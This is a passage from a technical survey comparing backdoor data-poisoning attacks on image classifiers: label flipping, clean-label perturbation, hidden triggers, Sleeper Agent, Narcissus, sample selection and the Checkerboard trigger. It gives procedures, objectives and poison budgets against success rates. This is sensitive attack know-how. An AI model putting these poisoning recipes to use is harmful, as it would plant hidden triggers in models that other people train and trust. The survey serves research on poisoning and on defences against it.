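An attacker can also use fewer poisoned images by designing a trigger that the model learns quickly. *Efficient Backdoor Attacks for Deep Neural Networks in Real-world Scenarios* (2023) describes a common method. The attacker trains a clean model, searches for one small pattern that makes it misclassify many different images, and uses that pattern as the trigger. The victim's model then has less to learn, because the pattern already tends to push images towards the wrong class. But the attacker needs a clean model trained on the victim's training set, which someone who contributes only a few images usually can't obtain.

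*Few-shot Backdoor Attacks via Neural Tangent Kernels* (2022) keeps the trigger and optimizes the poisoned training images instead. Simulating the victim's whole training run for every small change to an image would be too slow, so Hayase and Oh estimate the effect of each change with a neural tangent kernel, a mathematical approximation of how a network responds to training. In one example, their poisons reached an ASR of 90% with a tenth as many images as the baseline attack. They tested this on subsets of the classes in CIFAR-10 and ImageNet, so the tenfold reduction may not carry over to the full datasets.

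Optimized clean-label attacks should be compared with dirty-label attacks like these, because a comparison with a plain patch gives only the clean-label attacker the benefit of years of optimization. Suppose that a clean-label attack with a carefully designed trigger needs as many poisons as a plain corner patch with false labels, so that the budget ratio is 1. If the dirty-label attacker could reduce the number of poisons by selection as much as Xia and colleagues did, the ratio would be between 1.3 and 2.1. With Hayase and Oh's reduction, it would be 10.

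### Changing only the labels

Some attackers, such as crowd workers who annotate a dataset, can change labels but not images. Jha, Hayase and Oh (2023), in *Label Poisoning is All You Need*, introduced an attack called FLIP for this situation. The attacker trains models on ordinary dirty-label poisons, then searches for false labels on clean images that would push a model through similar training steps. *Space Over Statistic, Retraining Over Ranking* (2026) points out that the changed labels needn't all come from one class. On CIFAR-10, changing 1,000 labels, or 2%, gave an ASR of 99.4% in a one-to-one attack with a wave pattern as the trigger. With a trigger of three altered pixels, 1,500 changed labels gave only 29.9%. Xu, Yang and colleagues (2025), in *Breaking the Stealth-Potency Trade-off in Clean-Image Backdoors with Generative Trigger Optimization*, instead look for a variation that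 already occurs in the images, such as a shift in colour. They relabel the images that show it most clearly and use an image generator to add it at test time. The AAAI 2026 version of the paper reports an ASR of 97.9% on CIFAR-10 with a poisoning rate of "0.5% per source class", although its formula calculates the rate over the whole training set. The revised version calculates it over all images outside the target class, so 0.5% means 225 of 45,000 labels, or 0.45% of the full dataset. Its detailed results give an ASR of 100.0% at that rate and 98.5% with 45 changed labels. The attacker must tell the generator the true class of each test image, which an ordinary patch doesn't require.

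### The reported budgets side by side

The target-class rates given below for faces assume an average class of about 468 images. A rate can exceed 100% because dirty-label poisons come from outside the target class. For blending, γ is the test-time α divided by the training α.

| Attack | Dataset and model | Scope | m | m/N | m/N_t | ASR |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gu and colleagues, single pixel | MNIST, small convolutional network | One-to-one | Not stated | Not stated | Not stated | At least 99.91% |
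| Gu and colleagues, yellow square | US traffic signs, Faster R-CNN | One-to-one | Not stated | Not stated | Not stated | 90.3% |
| Chen and colleagues, medium glasses | YouTube faces, DeepID | All-to-one | 57 | 0.01% | 12% | About 90% |
| Chen and colleagues, blended noise, γ = 2.5 | YouTube faces, DeepID | All-to-one | 115 | 0.02% | 25% | 97.43% |
| Chen and colleagues, blended noise, γ = 1 | YouTube faces, DeepID | All-to-one | 1,154 | 0.19% | 247% | 93.15% |
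| Xia and colleagues, blended, random choice | CIFAR-10, VGG-16 | All-to-one | 500 | 1% | 10% | 87.6% |
| Xia and colleagues, blended, selected | CIFAR-10, VGG-16 | All-to-one | 500 | 1% | 10% | 92.1% |
| Jha and colleagues, labels only, wave pattern | CIFAR-10, ResNet-32 | One-to-one | 1,000 | 2% | 20% | 99.4% |
| Xu and colleagues, labels only, generated trigger | CIFAR-10, PreActResNet-18 | All-to-one | 225 | 0.45% | 4.5% | 97.9% or 100.0% |
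| Xu and colleagues, labels only, generated trigger | CIFAR-10, PreActResNet-18 | All-to-one | 45 | 0.09% | 0.9% | 98.5% |

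## Clean-label attacks that use data from every class

An attacker who can't assign false labels needs another way to make pictures of birds hard to classify. The attacks in this section use data from outside the target class. Most use it to train a surrogate model, which stands in for the victim's model while the attacker designs the poisons. Some also need images from the source class for the poisons to imitate. A public dataset provides all of this data, but someone who adds photographs to a private collection usually has only their own photographs.

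### Making target-class images harder to recognise

In the 2019 attack by Turner and colleagues, the attacker takes ordinary pictures from the target class and alters each one slightly to make it hard for a model to recognise. The attacker then adds the trigger and keeps the correct label. The researchers tested two ways of altering the pictures.

One uses a generative adversarial network (GAN), a model G that turns a list of numbers z into an image. The attacker trains it on images from the target class and one other class. For a bird x₁ and a frog x₂, the attacker then searches for the numbers that reproduce each picture most closely:

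zᵢ = argmin_z ‖xᵢ − G(z)‖₂.

Mixing the two gives the altered bird:

x = G((1 − τ)z₁ + τz₂).

At τ = 0.2, the result is a fifth of the way from bird to frog and still looks like a bird. (The printed formula has the two weights the other way round, but the example images and the choice of 0.2 only make sense with this version.)

The other method uses adversarial perturbation, a small change to an image that makes a model misclassify it. Given a surrogate model with parameters θ and loss L, the attacker looks for

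x_adv = argmax L(x′, y, θ) subject to ‖x′ − x‖ ≤ ε,

where y is the correct label. The surrogate is a model trained to resist such changes, because the changes that still fool it tend to resemble another class.

The limit here is ε = 300 on the total (Euclidean) size of the change, whereas most later papers limit the change to each pixel. A change of this size spread evenly over the 3,072 values of a CIFAR-10 image would alter each value by about 5.4 out of 255, but the attacker can concentrate it on fewer pixels. The attacker also adds the trigger, which doesn't count towards the limit.

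With a fully visible corner trigger, 75 perturbed images gave an ASR above 50% for half of the ten target classes. Even 1,250 unperturbed images of birds had reached that level for only one class. Perturbation therefore cut the number of poisoned images needed by a factor of more than 16 for most of the classes where it worked. The budget ratio is still above 1, because 75 falsely labelled images gave an ASR well above 50%.

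Adversarial perturbation worked better than the GAN. Turner and colleagues suggest that the GAN's images are blurry and so have the same weakness as the very noisy pictures of dogs.

The attacker can also make the trigger harder to see by raising or lowering pixel values by 16 out of 255, instead of replacing pixels with black and white. For the target class "dog", 75 poisoned images were no longer enough with fainter triggers, but 300 were. The trigger in one corner stopped working under data augmentation, the random flips and crops that trainers commonly apply. With a copy in all four corners, the attack worked better with augmentation than without it.

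The final version combines adversarial perturbation, faint triggers in all four corners and data augmentation. It needs about 300 poisoned examples, or 6% of the target class. At test time the attacker uses the trigger at full strength, so γ is about 16. Whenever the faint trigger had an ASR above 20%, the full-strength trigger raised it to nearly 100%.

The attack is all-to-one, and the victim trains from scratch. Turner and colleagues assume that the attacker knows the victim's architecture and training procedure and has data like the victim's. They also tried a surrogate with a different architecture, trained on a different dataset with the same ten classes. The attack became weaker but still did much better than one using unperturbed images.

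### Hiding the trigger from the training data

Saha, Subramanya and Pirsiavash (2019), in *Hidden Trigger Backdoor Attacks*, left the trigger out of the poisoned images. Their attack assumes the victim downloads a pretrained network and retrains only its last layer. That layer's only input is the list of features that the earlier layers compute from an image, so the attacker can work on those features directly.

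The attacker pastes the trigger, a small coloured patch, onto a source-class image to get s̃. Starting from a target-class image t, the attacker then looks for a poisoned image z that solves

min ‖f(z) − f(s̃)‖² subject to ‖z − t‖∞ < ε,

where f gives the features and ε is 16/255. The result still looks like a bird, but its features are close to those of a frog with the trigger. When the victim trains the last layer to label it "bird", that layer learns to label frogs with the trigger "bird" too.

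One such poison would work for only one frog and one position of the patch, so the attacker optimizes 100 poisons together. At each of 5,000 steps, the attacker draws 100 source images, pastes the patch at random positions, pairs each image with a nearby poison in feature space and moves the poisons closer to their paired images.

Saha and colleagues mostly tested the attack on pairs of ImageNet classes, with a network called AlexNet and 800 clean training images per class. With only two classes, every misclassified source image counts as a success, so the ASR is 100% minus the accuracy on triggered source images:

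| Poisons added | Share of the enlarged target class | ASR |
|---|---|---|
| 50 | 6% | 39.5% |
| 100 | 11% | 56.3% |
| 200 | 20% | 70.0% |
| 400 | 33% | 78.6% |

The paper's text gives the second share as 12.5% of a total that excludes the poisons, and the last as 33% of a total that includes them. In the same setup, falsely labelled images with a visible patch were about as effective.

ASR depended heavily on the size of the patch at test time. With 100 poisons, it was 37.0% for a patch of 15×15 pixels, 56.3% for 30×30 and 88.2% for 60×60. Enlarging the patch from 30×30 to 60×60 pixels, which quadruples its area, raised ASR more than quadrupling the number of poisons did. Part of this gain may come from the larger patch covering the object in the image. Increasing ε from 8/255 to 32/255 raised ASR by less than four percentage points.

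These are one-to-one attacks. Saha and colleagues also trained a 20-class model with 400 poisons and about 1,100 clean images per class. The attack success rate was 69.3% for a single source class but 30.7% when the trigger had to work on every class except the target. In a 1,000-class model, a one-to-one attack reached 36% with 400 poisons and 63.4% with 1,000.

On pairs of CIFAR-10 classes, 800 poisons gave an ASR of 81.8%. But each class had only 1,500 clean images for retraining, so the poisons made up about a fifth of the victim's data. The result therefore isn't comparable to using 800 poisons in the full dataset of 50,000 images.

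The attacker needs images from the source and target classes and the exact network that the victim will start from. The attack also depends on fixed features. When Saha and colleagues designed poisons for an earlier layer, ASR was 49.6% if the victim retrained only the last layer but 35.4% if the victim retrained the last three. In later tests, the attack could fail when the victim trained the whole network from scratch.

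### Making correct labels act like false ones

*Sleeper Agent* (Souri, Fowl and colleagues, 2021) addresses the case where the victim trains a model from scratch. Ideally, the attacker would choose the perturbations that make the fully trained model misclassify as many triggered source images as possible. But calculating how a small change to the perturbations affects the final model would mean working back through the whole training run, which takes too much computation for a deep network.

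*Sleeper Agent* looks at individual training steps instead. Each step moves the model's parameters according to the gradient of the loss on the training examples. A frog with the trigger and the false label "bird" has a gradient that pushes the model towards the backdoor. The attacker can't put that frog in the dataset, but can alter pictures of birds until their gradient points the same way. The quantity to minimise is

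A = 1 − (∇L_train · ∇L_adv) / (‖∇L_train‖ ‖∇L_adv‖),

where L_train is the loss on the poisoned birds with their correct labels and L_adv is the loss on triggered frogs labelled "bird". A is zero when the two gradients point in exactly the same direction. In effect, the attack tries to reproduce a dirty-label attack with correctly labelled images.

The procedure has four steps:

1. Train a surrogate model on the training data.
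2. Choose the target-class images with the largest gradients. A compares only directions, and an image with a tiny gradient would hardly move the model even if its direction were perfect.
3. Adjust the pixels of these images in 250 small steps to reduce A, changing none by more than 16/255.
4. At four evenly spaced points along the way, retrain the surrogate on the poisoned data, so that the gradients stay close to those of a model that has seen the poisons.

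At test time the attacker pastes on an 8×8 patch with no limit on its strength. It covers 6.25% of a CIFAR-10 image. The attack is one-to-one, and Souri and colleagues averaged over randomly chosen pairs of classes. With a ResNet-18 as both surrogate and victim, they measured:

| m | m/N_t | ASR |
|---|---|---|
| 50 | 1% | 24.71% |
| 100 | 2% | 49.76% |
| 250 | 5% | 72.48% |
| 400 | 8% | 81.44% |
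| 500 | 10% | 85.27% |

None of these budgets reached an average ASR of 90%, and using a set of four surrogates raised the last figure only to 88.45%. We therefore can't calculate a budget ratio at 90% ASR from these results. ASR also varied widely between pairs of classes. With 500 poisons, it was above 95% in most trials, so a minority of much less successful trials must have lowered the average.

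Much of the attack's success comes from choosing images and retraining the surrogate. With 500 poisons and neither step, ASR was 33.95%. Choosing images alone raised it to 63.49%, and retraining alone raised it to 59.42%.

ε made a big difference here, unlike in the attack by Saha and colleagues. At 8/255, 500 poisons had an ASR of 37.32%. By interpolation in the table above, about 75 poisons would reach the same ASR at 16/255, so halving ε lowered the ASR as much as removing 85% of the poisons would. This is probably because a small change is enough to steer the features of a fixed, known network, whereas here the poisons have to keep working while the victim network learns its features.

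On ImageNet, ASR was 44% with 500 poisons and 27.33% with 250. An ImageNet class has roughly 1,300 images, so 500 poisons are more than a third of the target class.

The attacker needs the victim's training data to train the surrogate, but doesn't need the victim's parameters. Knowing the victim's architecture helps a lot. Poisons designed on a ResNet-18 had an ASR of 29.10% against a MobileNetV2 and 31.96% against a VGG11, compared with 72.92% and 75.15% when the surrogate had the same architecture as the victim. Using several surrogates with architectures different from the victim's gave an average ASR of 53.60%.

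Souri and colleagues also tried poisoning correctly labelled images from all classes instead of just the target class. This falls outside the usual definition of a clean-label backdoor attack, and it means the size of the target class no longer limits the number of poisons. But each poison was less effective. ASR was 41.90% with 500 poisons and 66.51% with 1,500, both lower than with 500 poisons from the target class. An attacker might still have no better option on a dataset with small classes.

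### Training the trigger

In *Sleeper Agent* the attacker can use any patch and optimizes only the poisoned images. Huynh, Nguyen and colleagues, in *COMBAT*, a paper from 2024, optimize the trigger. They train a generator, a network g that produces a different noise pattern for each image. The poisoned image is

G(x) = (x + η·Q(g(x))) ∗ k,

where η limits the strength of the noise, Q removes its fine detail and k is a slight blur. The blur also changes the image and isn't covered by η, so the total change to a pixel can be larger.

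The best trigger depends on how the victim's model responds to poisoning, but the victim trains that model only after the attacker has chosen the trigger. Huynh and colleagues therefore alternate between updating a surrogate model and updating the trigger generator. The surrogate trains, as the victim would, on batches in which some target-class images carry the current trigger. The generator learns to make the surrogate classify triggered images from any class as the target class, with a penalty for strong noise.

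The generator's loss also includes a term that penalizes triggers that make a clean model misclassify images. Without that term, the generator learned noise that fools models whether or not they have been poisoned. ASR on CIFAR-10 was 94.72% with half of the target class poisoned and 91.29% with no poisons. With the term, ASR was 97.73% with the poisons and 6.60% without them. Any report of a high ASR from very few poisons therefore needs the same test with zero poisons, especially if the trigger is optimized noise.

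The 97.73% figure is for η = 10/255 and 2,500 poisons, or 5% of CIFAR-10. With 25 poisons and η = 16/255, ASR was 72.31%. Souri and colleagues needed 250 poisons for about the same ASR in a one-to-one attack, but their poisons contain no trigger, while those of Huynh and colleagues contain the same kind of noise that the attacker uses at test time. The test with zero poisons used η = 10/255, and noise at 16/255 may fool a clean model more often.

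The attack is all-to-one, the victim trains from scratch, and γ is 1. The attacker needs training data from every class but doesn't necessarily need to know the victim's architecture. On CIFAR-10, triggers designed on one network had ASRs of 98.70% and 97.10% against two other convolutional networks and 87.10% against a vision transformer, which has a quite different design. On a ten-class subset of ImageNet with 13,000 images, the ASR against the transformer was only 23.11%. Huynh and colleagues attribute this to the dataset being too small to train a transformer well.

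The trigger that Yu and colleagues derived from their error bound combines noise that fools a clean network with a shortcut pattern, each in its own part of the image. The attacker trains a small network on half of the victim's training data, then uses it to compute the fooling noise for everything except the top left corner. A second, two-layer network learns to tell the noisy images from clean ones, while the attacker adjusts the corner to make that task as easy as possible. Keeping the two parts separate matters because the fooling noise differs from image to image, while the corner pattern looks much the same on all of them.

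At test time, the attacker repeats the procedure on the image to be misclassified, with the same ε as in training. The attack is all-to-one, the victim trains from scratch, and the attacker doesn't know the victim's architecture. For a ResNet-18 on CIFAR-10, the results were:

| ε | 300 poisons | 500 poisons | 1,000 poisons |
|---|---|---|---|
| 8/255 | 14% | 33% | 47% |
| 16/255 | 86% | 93% | 94% |
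| 24/255 | 96% | 99% | 99% |
| 32/255 | 98% | 99% | 99% |

Doubling ε from 8/255 to 16/255 helped the attack far more than tripling the number of poisons. Since ε applies to both training and test images here, the table doesn't show whether the increase matters more for training images or for test images.

These ASRs seem to include test images that already belong to the target class, because Yu and colleagues describe 10% as the lowest possible value on CIFAR-10. If all of those images count as successes, an ASR of 93% corresponds to about 92% on the other classes, and an ASR of 14% corresponds to about 4%.

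On CIFAR-100, the attack had a 92% success rate with 400 poisoned images and a perturbation limit of 16/255. Those images made up 0.8% of the dataset but 80% of the target class, so the attacker had few left to poison. The model's accuracy on clean images was 72%, compared with 76% for a model trained on clean data.

### Choosing which target-class images to poison

An attacker can also leave the images and the trigger as they are and choose target-class images that are already hard to recognise. Gao, Li and colleagues proposed this in *Not All Samples Are Born Equal* (2023). The attacker trains a surrogate on the complete dataset and ranks the target-class images by their loss, the size of their gradient, or how often the surrogate forgets them during training. *Wicked Oddities* ranks images by the size of the model's error and also reports a higher ASR from poisoning the hard ones.

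Wu and colleagues compared the three rankings in 2025 and added one of their own, which also considers which classes the model confuses an image with. Suppose that the model mistakes birds for class c a total of n_c times during training. Mistakes in favour of that class then get the weight

1 − log(1 + n_c) / Σ_k log(1 + n_k),

and an image's score is the weighted sum of its mistakes. The weighting favours birds that the model confuses with unusual classes, so the chosen images don't all resemble, say, aeroplanes. This should help an all-to-one attack, whose trigger has to override the features of every class.

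With 500 poisons on CIFAR-10, they measured these ASRs for two ordinary triggers, a corner patch and a faintly blended picture:

| How the attacker chose the images | Corner patch | Blended picture |
|---|---|---|
| At random | 37.24% | 53.41% |
| Highest loss | 52.71% | 59.43% |
| Largest gradient | 52.56% | 58.45% |
| Most often forgotten | 71.74% | 71.05% |
| Forgotten, weighted by class (best version) | 82.13% | 84.88% |

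The last row makes the method look slightly better than it is, because Wu and colleagues tried four versions of the weighting and the best one differs between the triggers. The formula above is the best version for the corner patch.

In a separate experiment, poisoning 500 selected images worked better than poisoning 1,250 random ones. The selected images gave an ASR of 70.03% with a corner patch and 70.65% with a blended picture, compared with 34.09% and 52.03% for the random images. With the blended picture, increasing the number of random images from 500 to 1,250 didn't raise ASR.

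The weighting's advantage over random selection shrinks as the attacker poisons more of the class, because the attacker has to accept more easy images. On CIFAR-100 with a corner patch, 100 poisons gave an ASR of 7.49% when chosen at random and 80.48% when chosen with the best version of the weighting. With 250 poisons, which is half of the class, the figures were 51.49% and 85.06%.

Wu and colleagues also applied their selection to the optimized noise trigger of Zeng and colleagues, and two poisoned images gave an ASR of 96.12% on CIFAR-10. If the result holds up, this is the smallest budget of any attack in this section. But this kind of noise can fool a clean model by itself, so we can't tell how much the poisoning contributed without the ASR for zero poisons.

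Selection works even if the surrogate and the victim have different architectures, but the attacker needs more data than in some other attacks. Yu and colleagues point out that Gao and colleagues' method assumes access to the entire training set, while their own attack uses half of it.

### The conditions side by side

In the table below, every victim trains from scratch except in the attack by Saha and colleagues, where the victim retrains only the last layer of a known network. The target-class rates for that attack include the added poisons in the total.

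| Attack and dataset | What the attacker needs | Scope | Change to each poisoned image | Trigger at test | m | m/N_t | ASR |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Turner and colleagues, visible trigger, CIFAR-10 | Similar data, victim's architecture and training procedure | All-to-one | Total change of 300, plus corner pattern | Same pattern | 75 | 1.5% | Above 50% for half the classes |
| Turner and colleagues, faint trigger, CIFAR-10 | Same | All-to-one | Total change of 300, plus corner patterns of strength 16/255 | Same patterns, γ ≈ 16 | 300 | 6% | Nearly 100% wherever the faint trigger exceeded 20% |
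| Saha and colleagues, two ImageNet classes | Source and target images, victim's pretrained network | One-to-one | 16/255, no trigger | 30×30 patch, no limit on strength | 100 | 11% | 56.3% |
| Saha and colleagues, 20 ImageNet classes | Same, with images from all source classes | All-to-one | 16/255, no trigger | 30×30 patch, no limit on strength | 400 | 27% | 30.7% |
| Souri and colleagues, CIFAR-10 | Training data, victim's architecture | One-to-one | 16/255, no trigger | 8×8 patch, no limit on strength | 500 | 10% | 85.27% |
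| Huynh and colleagues, CIFAR-10 | Training data | All-to-one | Noise of 10/255, plus blur | Same, γ = 1 | 2,500 | 50% | 97.73% |
| Huynh and colleagues, CIFAR-10 | Training data | All-to-one | Noise of 16/255, plus blur | Same, γ = 1 | 25 | 0.5% | 72.31% |
| Yu and colleagues, CIFAR-10 | Half of the training data | All-to-one | 16/255 | Same, γ = 1 | 500 | 10% | 93% |
| Wu and colleagues, corner patch, CIFAR-10 | Entire training set | All-to-one | Visible patch | Same patch | 500 | 10% | 82.13% |

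## Clean-label attacks that use only the target class

An attacker limited to the target class can't use most of the attacks described so far. Other clean-label attacks rely only on the trigger and the choice of images to put it on, both of which this attacker controls.

### A fixed wave pattern

The earliest of these attacks is known as SIG. Barni, Kallas and Tondi (2019), in *A new Backdoor Attack in CNNs by training set corruption*, added one faint, fixed pattern to some of the target-class training images, kept their labels, and added the same pattern to test images from other classes. The attacker doesn't need to train a surrogate model or know the victim's model.

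They chose the pattern to suit the dataset. The handwritten digits in MNIST have a dark, even background, so a network can easily detect a slow change in brightness across the image that people hardly notice. The pattern for MNIST is therefore a ramp,

v = jΔ/n,

where j is the pixel's column, n the number of columns and Δ the strength. Traffic signs have too much texture for a ramp to stand out, so there the pattern is a wave,

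v = Δ sin(2πjf/n),

which repeats f times across the image. Later papers that test SIG usually mean the wave.

The original budgets were large. Barni and colleagues poisoned 20% to 40% of the training images of one MNIST digit, and each digit has about 6,000. The table gives ASRs for a ramp with Δ = 30, and the figures in brackets are for the ramp's strength doubled at test time.

| Target digit | 1,200 poisons | 1,800 poisons | 2,400 poisons |
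|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 77% (91%) | 71% (88%) | 85% (96%) |
| 4 | 23% (34%) | 67% (86%) | 69% (88%) |
| 7 | 28% (45%) | 49% (77%) | 70% (86%) |
| 9 | 67% (86%) | 73% (88%) | 91% (99%) |

Without the stronger test-time ramp, the average attack success rate over the four digits rose from 49% to 79% when the number of poisoned samples doubled. The success rate fell quickly with fewer than 1,200 poisoned samples.

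The traffic-sign experiments used 16 classes of about 1,000 training images each, with 20% of the target class (about 200 images) poisoned. With the strongest test-time wave tested, ASR was between 78% and 93%, depending on the target sign. These figures average only the seven classes that were easiest to attack, so the all-to-one ASR must have been lower. Poisoning more of the target class didn't raise ASR much.

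Barni and colleagues conclude that an attack with correct labels must poison about ten times as large a percentage of the data as an attack with false labels. They compare their attack with a false-label attack that needed 1% to 4%. But their 20% to 40% is a share of one digit's images, which is only 2% to 4% of MNIST. If the false-label figure is a share of the whole training set, the two attacks needed about the same number of poisons.

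### A trigger optimized for the target class

A pattern chosen by hand has no particular connection to the target class. Zeng and colleagues, whose Narcissus attack appeared as a preprint in 2022 and at the security conference CCS in 2023, instead optimize a trigger that makes a model more confident that a bird is a bird. The trigger is the noise δ that solves

min Σ L(f(x + δ), t), with no pixel of δ larger than ε,

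where the sum runs over the attacker's target-class images x, f is a surrogate model and L its loss. The attacker uses the same δ for every image.

This formula doesn't require any pictures of frogs. Zeng and colleagues describe δ as pointing towards the inside of the target class, which here is birds. The inside of the bird class depends mostly on the birds, whereas noise that pushes a bird across the boundary into another class depends on where that other class lies.

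The difficulty is the surrogate, because a model that has seen only birds has no reason to learn what distinguishes them. The attack gets round this with public images:

1. Train a surrogate on public images of other classes from a similar domain.
2. Fine-tune it on the attacker's target-class images for five rounds.
3. Start with a blank δ and adjust it over 1,000 steps to reduce the loss, cutting any pixel back to 16/255 if it exceeds that limit.
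4. Add δ to a few randomly chosen target-class images and submit them with their correct labels.
5. At test time, add δ at three times its training strength.

The attacker could instead train on the public images and the birds together, with similar results. But with the two-stage version, switching to a different target class requires repeating only the fine-tuning.

| Victim's dataset | Public images for the surrogate | m | ASR |
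|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | Tiny-ImageNet | 25 | 97.36% |
| PubFig, faces of 83 public figures | CelebA | 3 | 99.89% |
| Tiny-ImageNet | Caltech-256 | 50 | 85.81% |

Zeng and colleagues had to poison 70% of the target class, or 3,500 images, before a plain patch or blended picture with correct labels exceeded a 90% attack success rate (ASR) on CIFAR-10. At that level, accuracy on clean images of the class had fallen from 94% to about 85%. At 25 poisoned images, Narcissus had a somewhat higher ASR than the falsely labelled patch.

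The term "target-class-only" does not count the public images that the attacker also needs. These must come from a second dataset that resembles the victim's, although Zeng and colleagues made sure that the two had no classes in common. They argue that an attacker could realistically get such images because a company collecting face photographs usually says what they are for, and anyone can then gather other faces from the internet.

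The public images matter more than the fine-tuning. With 25 poisons on CIFAR-10, a surrogate trained on none of the victim's bird images produced a trigger with an ASR of 85.88%. One round of fine-tuning raised this to 90.61% and five rounds to 97.36%, but ten rounds lowered it to 85.74%. The proposed explanation for the drop is that the optimization has little left to improve when the surrogate already classifies every bird with very high confidence.

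The best number of rounds also depends on how long the attacker optimizes the trigger. With 150 steps instead of 1,000, five rounds gave an ASR of 77.17% and fifteen gave 90.51%. Zeng and colleagues chose five rounds and 1,000 steps by measuring ASR on poisoned victim models. A real attacker with only target-class data can't run that test on the victim's data, so it is fairer to expect an ASR between 84% and 97% than one of 97%.

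This trigger's success is a little surprising. According to Yu and colleagues' error bound, a trigger should make birds hard for a clean network to classify. The Narcissus trigger makes them easier, which should weaken the effect of each poison. A likely explanation is that the victim already learns features resembling the trigger from ordinary birds, so it needs to learn less from the poisons.

If so, the trigger might also fool an unpoisoned model, as some of Huynh and colleagues' optimized noise did. Zeng and colleagues report an ASR of only 0.44% for an unpoisoned CIFAR-10 model, but they don't specify in the table which trigger they used.

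### Poisoning the most unusual images

In Narcissus, the attacker picks the images to poison at random. Images that are hard to classify should work better, but the usual ways of finding them require a model trained on all the classes. *Wicked Oddities* (Nguyen et al., ICLR 2025) instead selects images that don't resemble the rest of the target class, such as birds that don't look like other birds.

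The attacker downloads a pretrained model g that turns an image into a list of features, and computes z = g(x) for every target-class image. The distance between two images is one minus the cosine similarity of their features:

d(xᵢ, xⱼ) = 1 − (zᵢ · zⱼ) / (‖zᵢ‖ ‖zⱼ‖).

An image's score is its average distance to its k nearest neighbours in the class, with k = 50 by default. The attacker poisons the m images with the highest scores.

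Nguyen and colleagues mainly used VICReg, a network trained on ImageNet without labels. They tested three triggers on CIFAR-10 with a ResNet-18 as the victim model: a small checkerboard patch, a blended picture of Hello Kitty and the SIG wave.

| Trigger | How the attacker chose the images | 250 poisons | 500 poisons | 1,000 poisons |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Patch | At random | 30.81% | 45.01% | 78.28% |
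| Patch | Most unusual | 86.24% | 91.68% | 98.84% |
| Blended picture | At random | 28.94% | 37.55% | 44.26% |
| Blended picture | Most unusual | 44.64% | 52.90% | 66.45% |
| Wave | At random | 50.28% | 60.54% | 78.45% |
| Wave | Most unusual | 76.35% | 80.59% | 86.45% |

For the patch and the blended picture, 250 unusual images gave a higher ASR than 1,000 random ones. For the wave, interpolation suggests that 250 unusual images were as effective as about 940 random ones. Choosing unusual images therefore cut the required number of poisoned images to about a quarter for all three triggers, even though their ASRs differ widely.

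The choice of k made little difference. With 500 poisons and the wave, ASR was 82.35% for k = 5 and 77.34% for k = 5,000, which compares each image with the entire class. Choosing images at random gave 60.54%, so most of the benefit comes from picking images that are unusual for the class as a whole.

Seeing the other classes would have helped surprisingly little. Nguyen and colleagues also ranked images by the loss of a model trained on all of CIFAR-10, as Gao and colleagues had proposed. With 500 poisons, this gave 87.62% for the patch and 80.76% for the wave, compared with 91.68% and 80.59% for the pretrained features. The ranking by loss was better for the blended picture, at 58.20% against 52.90%. (Their comparison prints 66.45% instead of 52.90%, but that is the result for 1,000 poisons.)

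Selecting which images to poison also helps when the trigger is optimized. With the Narcissus trigger and 25 poisoned images on CIFAR-10, ASR was 89.65% for unusual images, 56.16% for random ones and 13.06% for the most typical ones. The result for random images is far below the 97.36% that Zeng and colleagues reported for the same attack. The spread from 13% to 90% suggests that competition between the trigger and the image content matters even when the trigger resembles the target class.

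Choosing unusual images to poison helped the patch attack much less on GTSRB, a set of 39,209 German traffic-sign images in 43 classes. Poisoning 5% of the target class gave an ASR of 5.72% with random images and 10.37% with unusual ones. The small number of poisoned images (75, compared with 250 on CIFAR-10) doesn't explain the low ASR, because poisoning 300 unusual images, or 20% of the class, raised it to only 18.13%.

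The wave trigger did better there, as it had for Barni and colleagues. With 75 poisoned images, its ASR was 47.63% when the images were chosen at random and 54.85% when they were chosen for being unusual. So choosing which images to poison can multiply the effect of a trigger that the model is already learning, but it helped little when the model barely learned the trigger.

### An alternating pattern that needs no data

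The Checkerboard attack, published by Yang and colleagues in May 2026, derives its trigger from a general property of photographs, so the attacker can design it without any images or a pretrained model. The attacker then adds the trigger to randomly chosen target-class images.

#### The separability objective

Their starting point is that a trigger should stand out from the ways in which images naturally differ. Suppose that clean images have covariance Σ, and that adding a trigger with pattern δ and strength ε moves every image by εδ. To see how well the trigger separates the two groups, look at the images along a single direction u and compute

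(difference between the group averages along u)² / (sum of the two variances along u).

This is Fisher's discriminant ratio. The trigger shifts the average by εδ and leaves the spread unchanged, so the ratio is (ε uᵀδ)² / (2 uᵀΣu). It is largest when u is proportional to Σ⁻¹δ, where it equals

(ε²/2) δᵀΣ⁻¹δ.

The best pattern δ therefore maximises δᵀΣ⁻¹δ while keeping every pixel of δ between −1 and 1. This favours directions in which clean images vary little.

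#### Why alternating pixels maximize it

The attacker can't compute Σ without data, so Yang and colleagues make two simplifications. They require the pattern to be the same in the red, green and blue channels, so that it changes only brightness. They also assume that images are locally smooth, meaning that each pixel usually resembles the pixels above, below, left and right of it. For a brightness pattern g, the quantity to maximize becomes

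λ Σ (gᵢ − gⱼ)² + β Σ gᵢ²,

where the first sum runs over all pairs of neighbouring pixels, the second over all pixels, and λ and β are any positive numbers.

The solution takes only a few lines. Every g lies between −1 and 1, so (gᵢ − gⱼ)² is at most 4, and reaches 4 only if one neighbour is 1 and the other −1. Each gᵢ² is at most 1. A checkerboard reaches all of these limits at once, because every black square on a chessboard has only white neighbours. Any other pattern falls short somewhere, except the same checkerboard with its colours swapped. The trigger is therefore

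g = (−1)^(row + column),

whatever the values of λ and β.

#### How far the theory explains the result

The derivation doesn't show that a network will learn the pattern, so Yang and colleagues compared several patterns on CIFAR-10, testing each with 20 poisoned images at 10/255 and without amplifying it at test time.

Their objective gives a prediction for each pattern. A 32×32 image has 1,984 pairs of neighbouring pixels. For a pattern made only of 1s and −1s, the second sum is always the same, so the score depends only on how many pairs have opposite signs.

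| Pattern | Neighbouring pairs with opposite signs | ASR |
|---|---|---|
| Checkerboard of single pixels | 1,984 | 95.72% |
| Vertical stripes, one pixel wide | 992 | 84.01% |
| Horizontal stripes, one pixel wide | 992 | 58.44% |
| Random black and white speckle | About 992 | 4.15% |
| Checkerboard of 2×2 blocks | 960 | 33.93% |

The trigger with the best score on the objective also has the highest ASR, but the objective doesn't predict how the other triggers rank. Stripes and random speckle have about the same score, yet their ASRs differ by at least 54 percentage points. Regularity seems to matter a great deal, and the objective doesn't account for two of its advantages. A convolutional network applies the same small filters everywhere in the image, so it can detect a repeating pattern with a single filter, and the pattern survives when the trainer shifts or crops the image.

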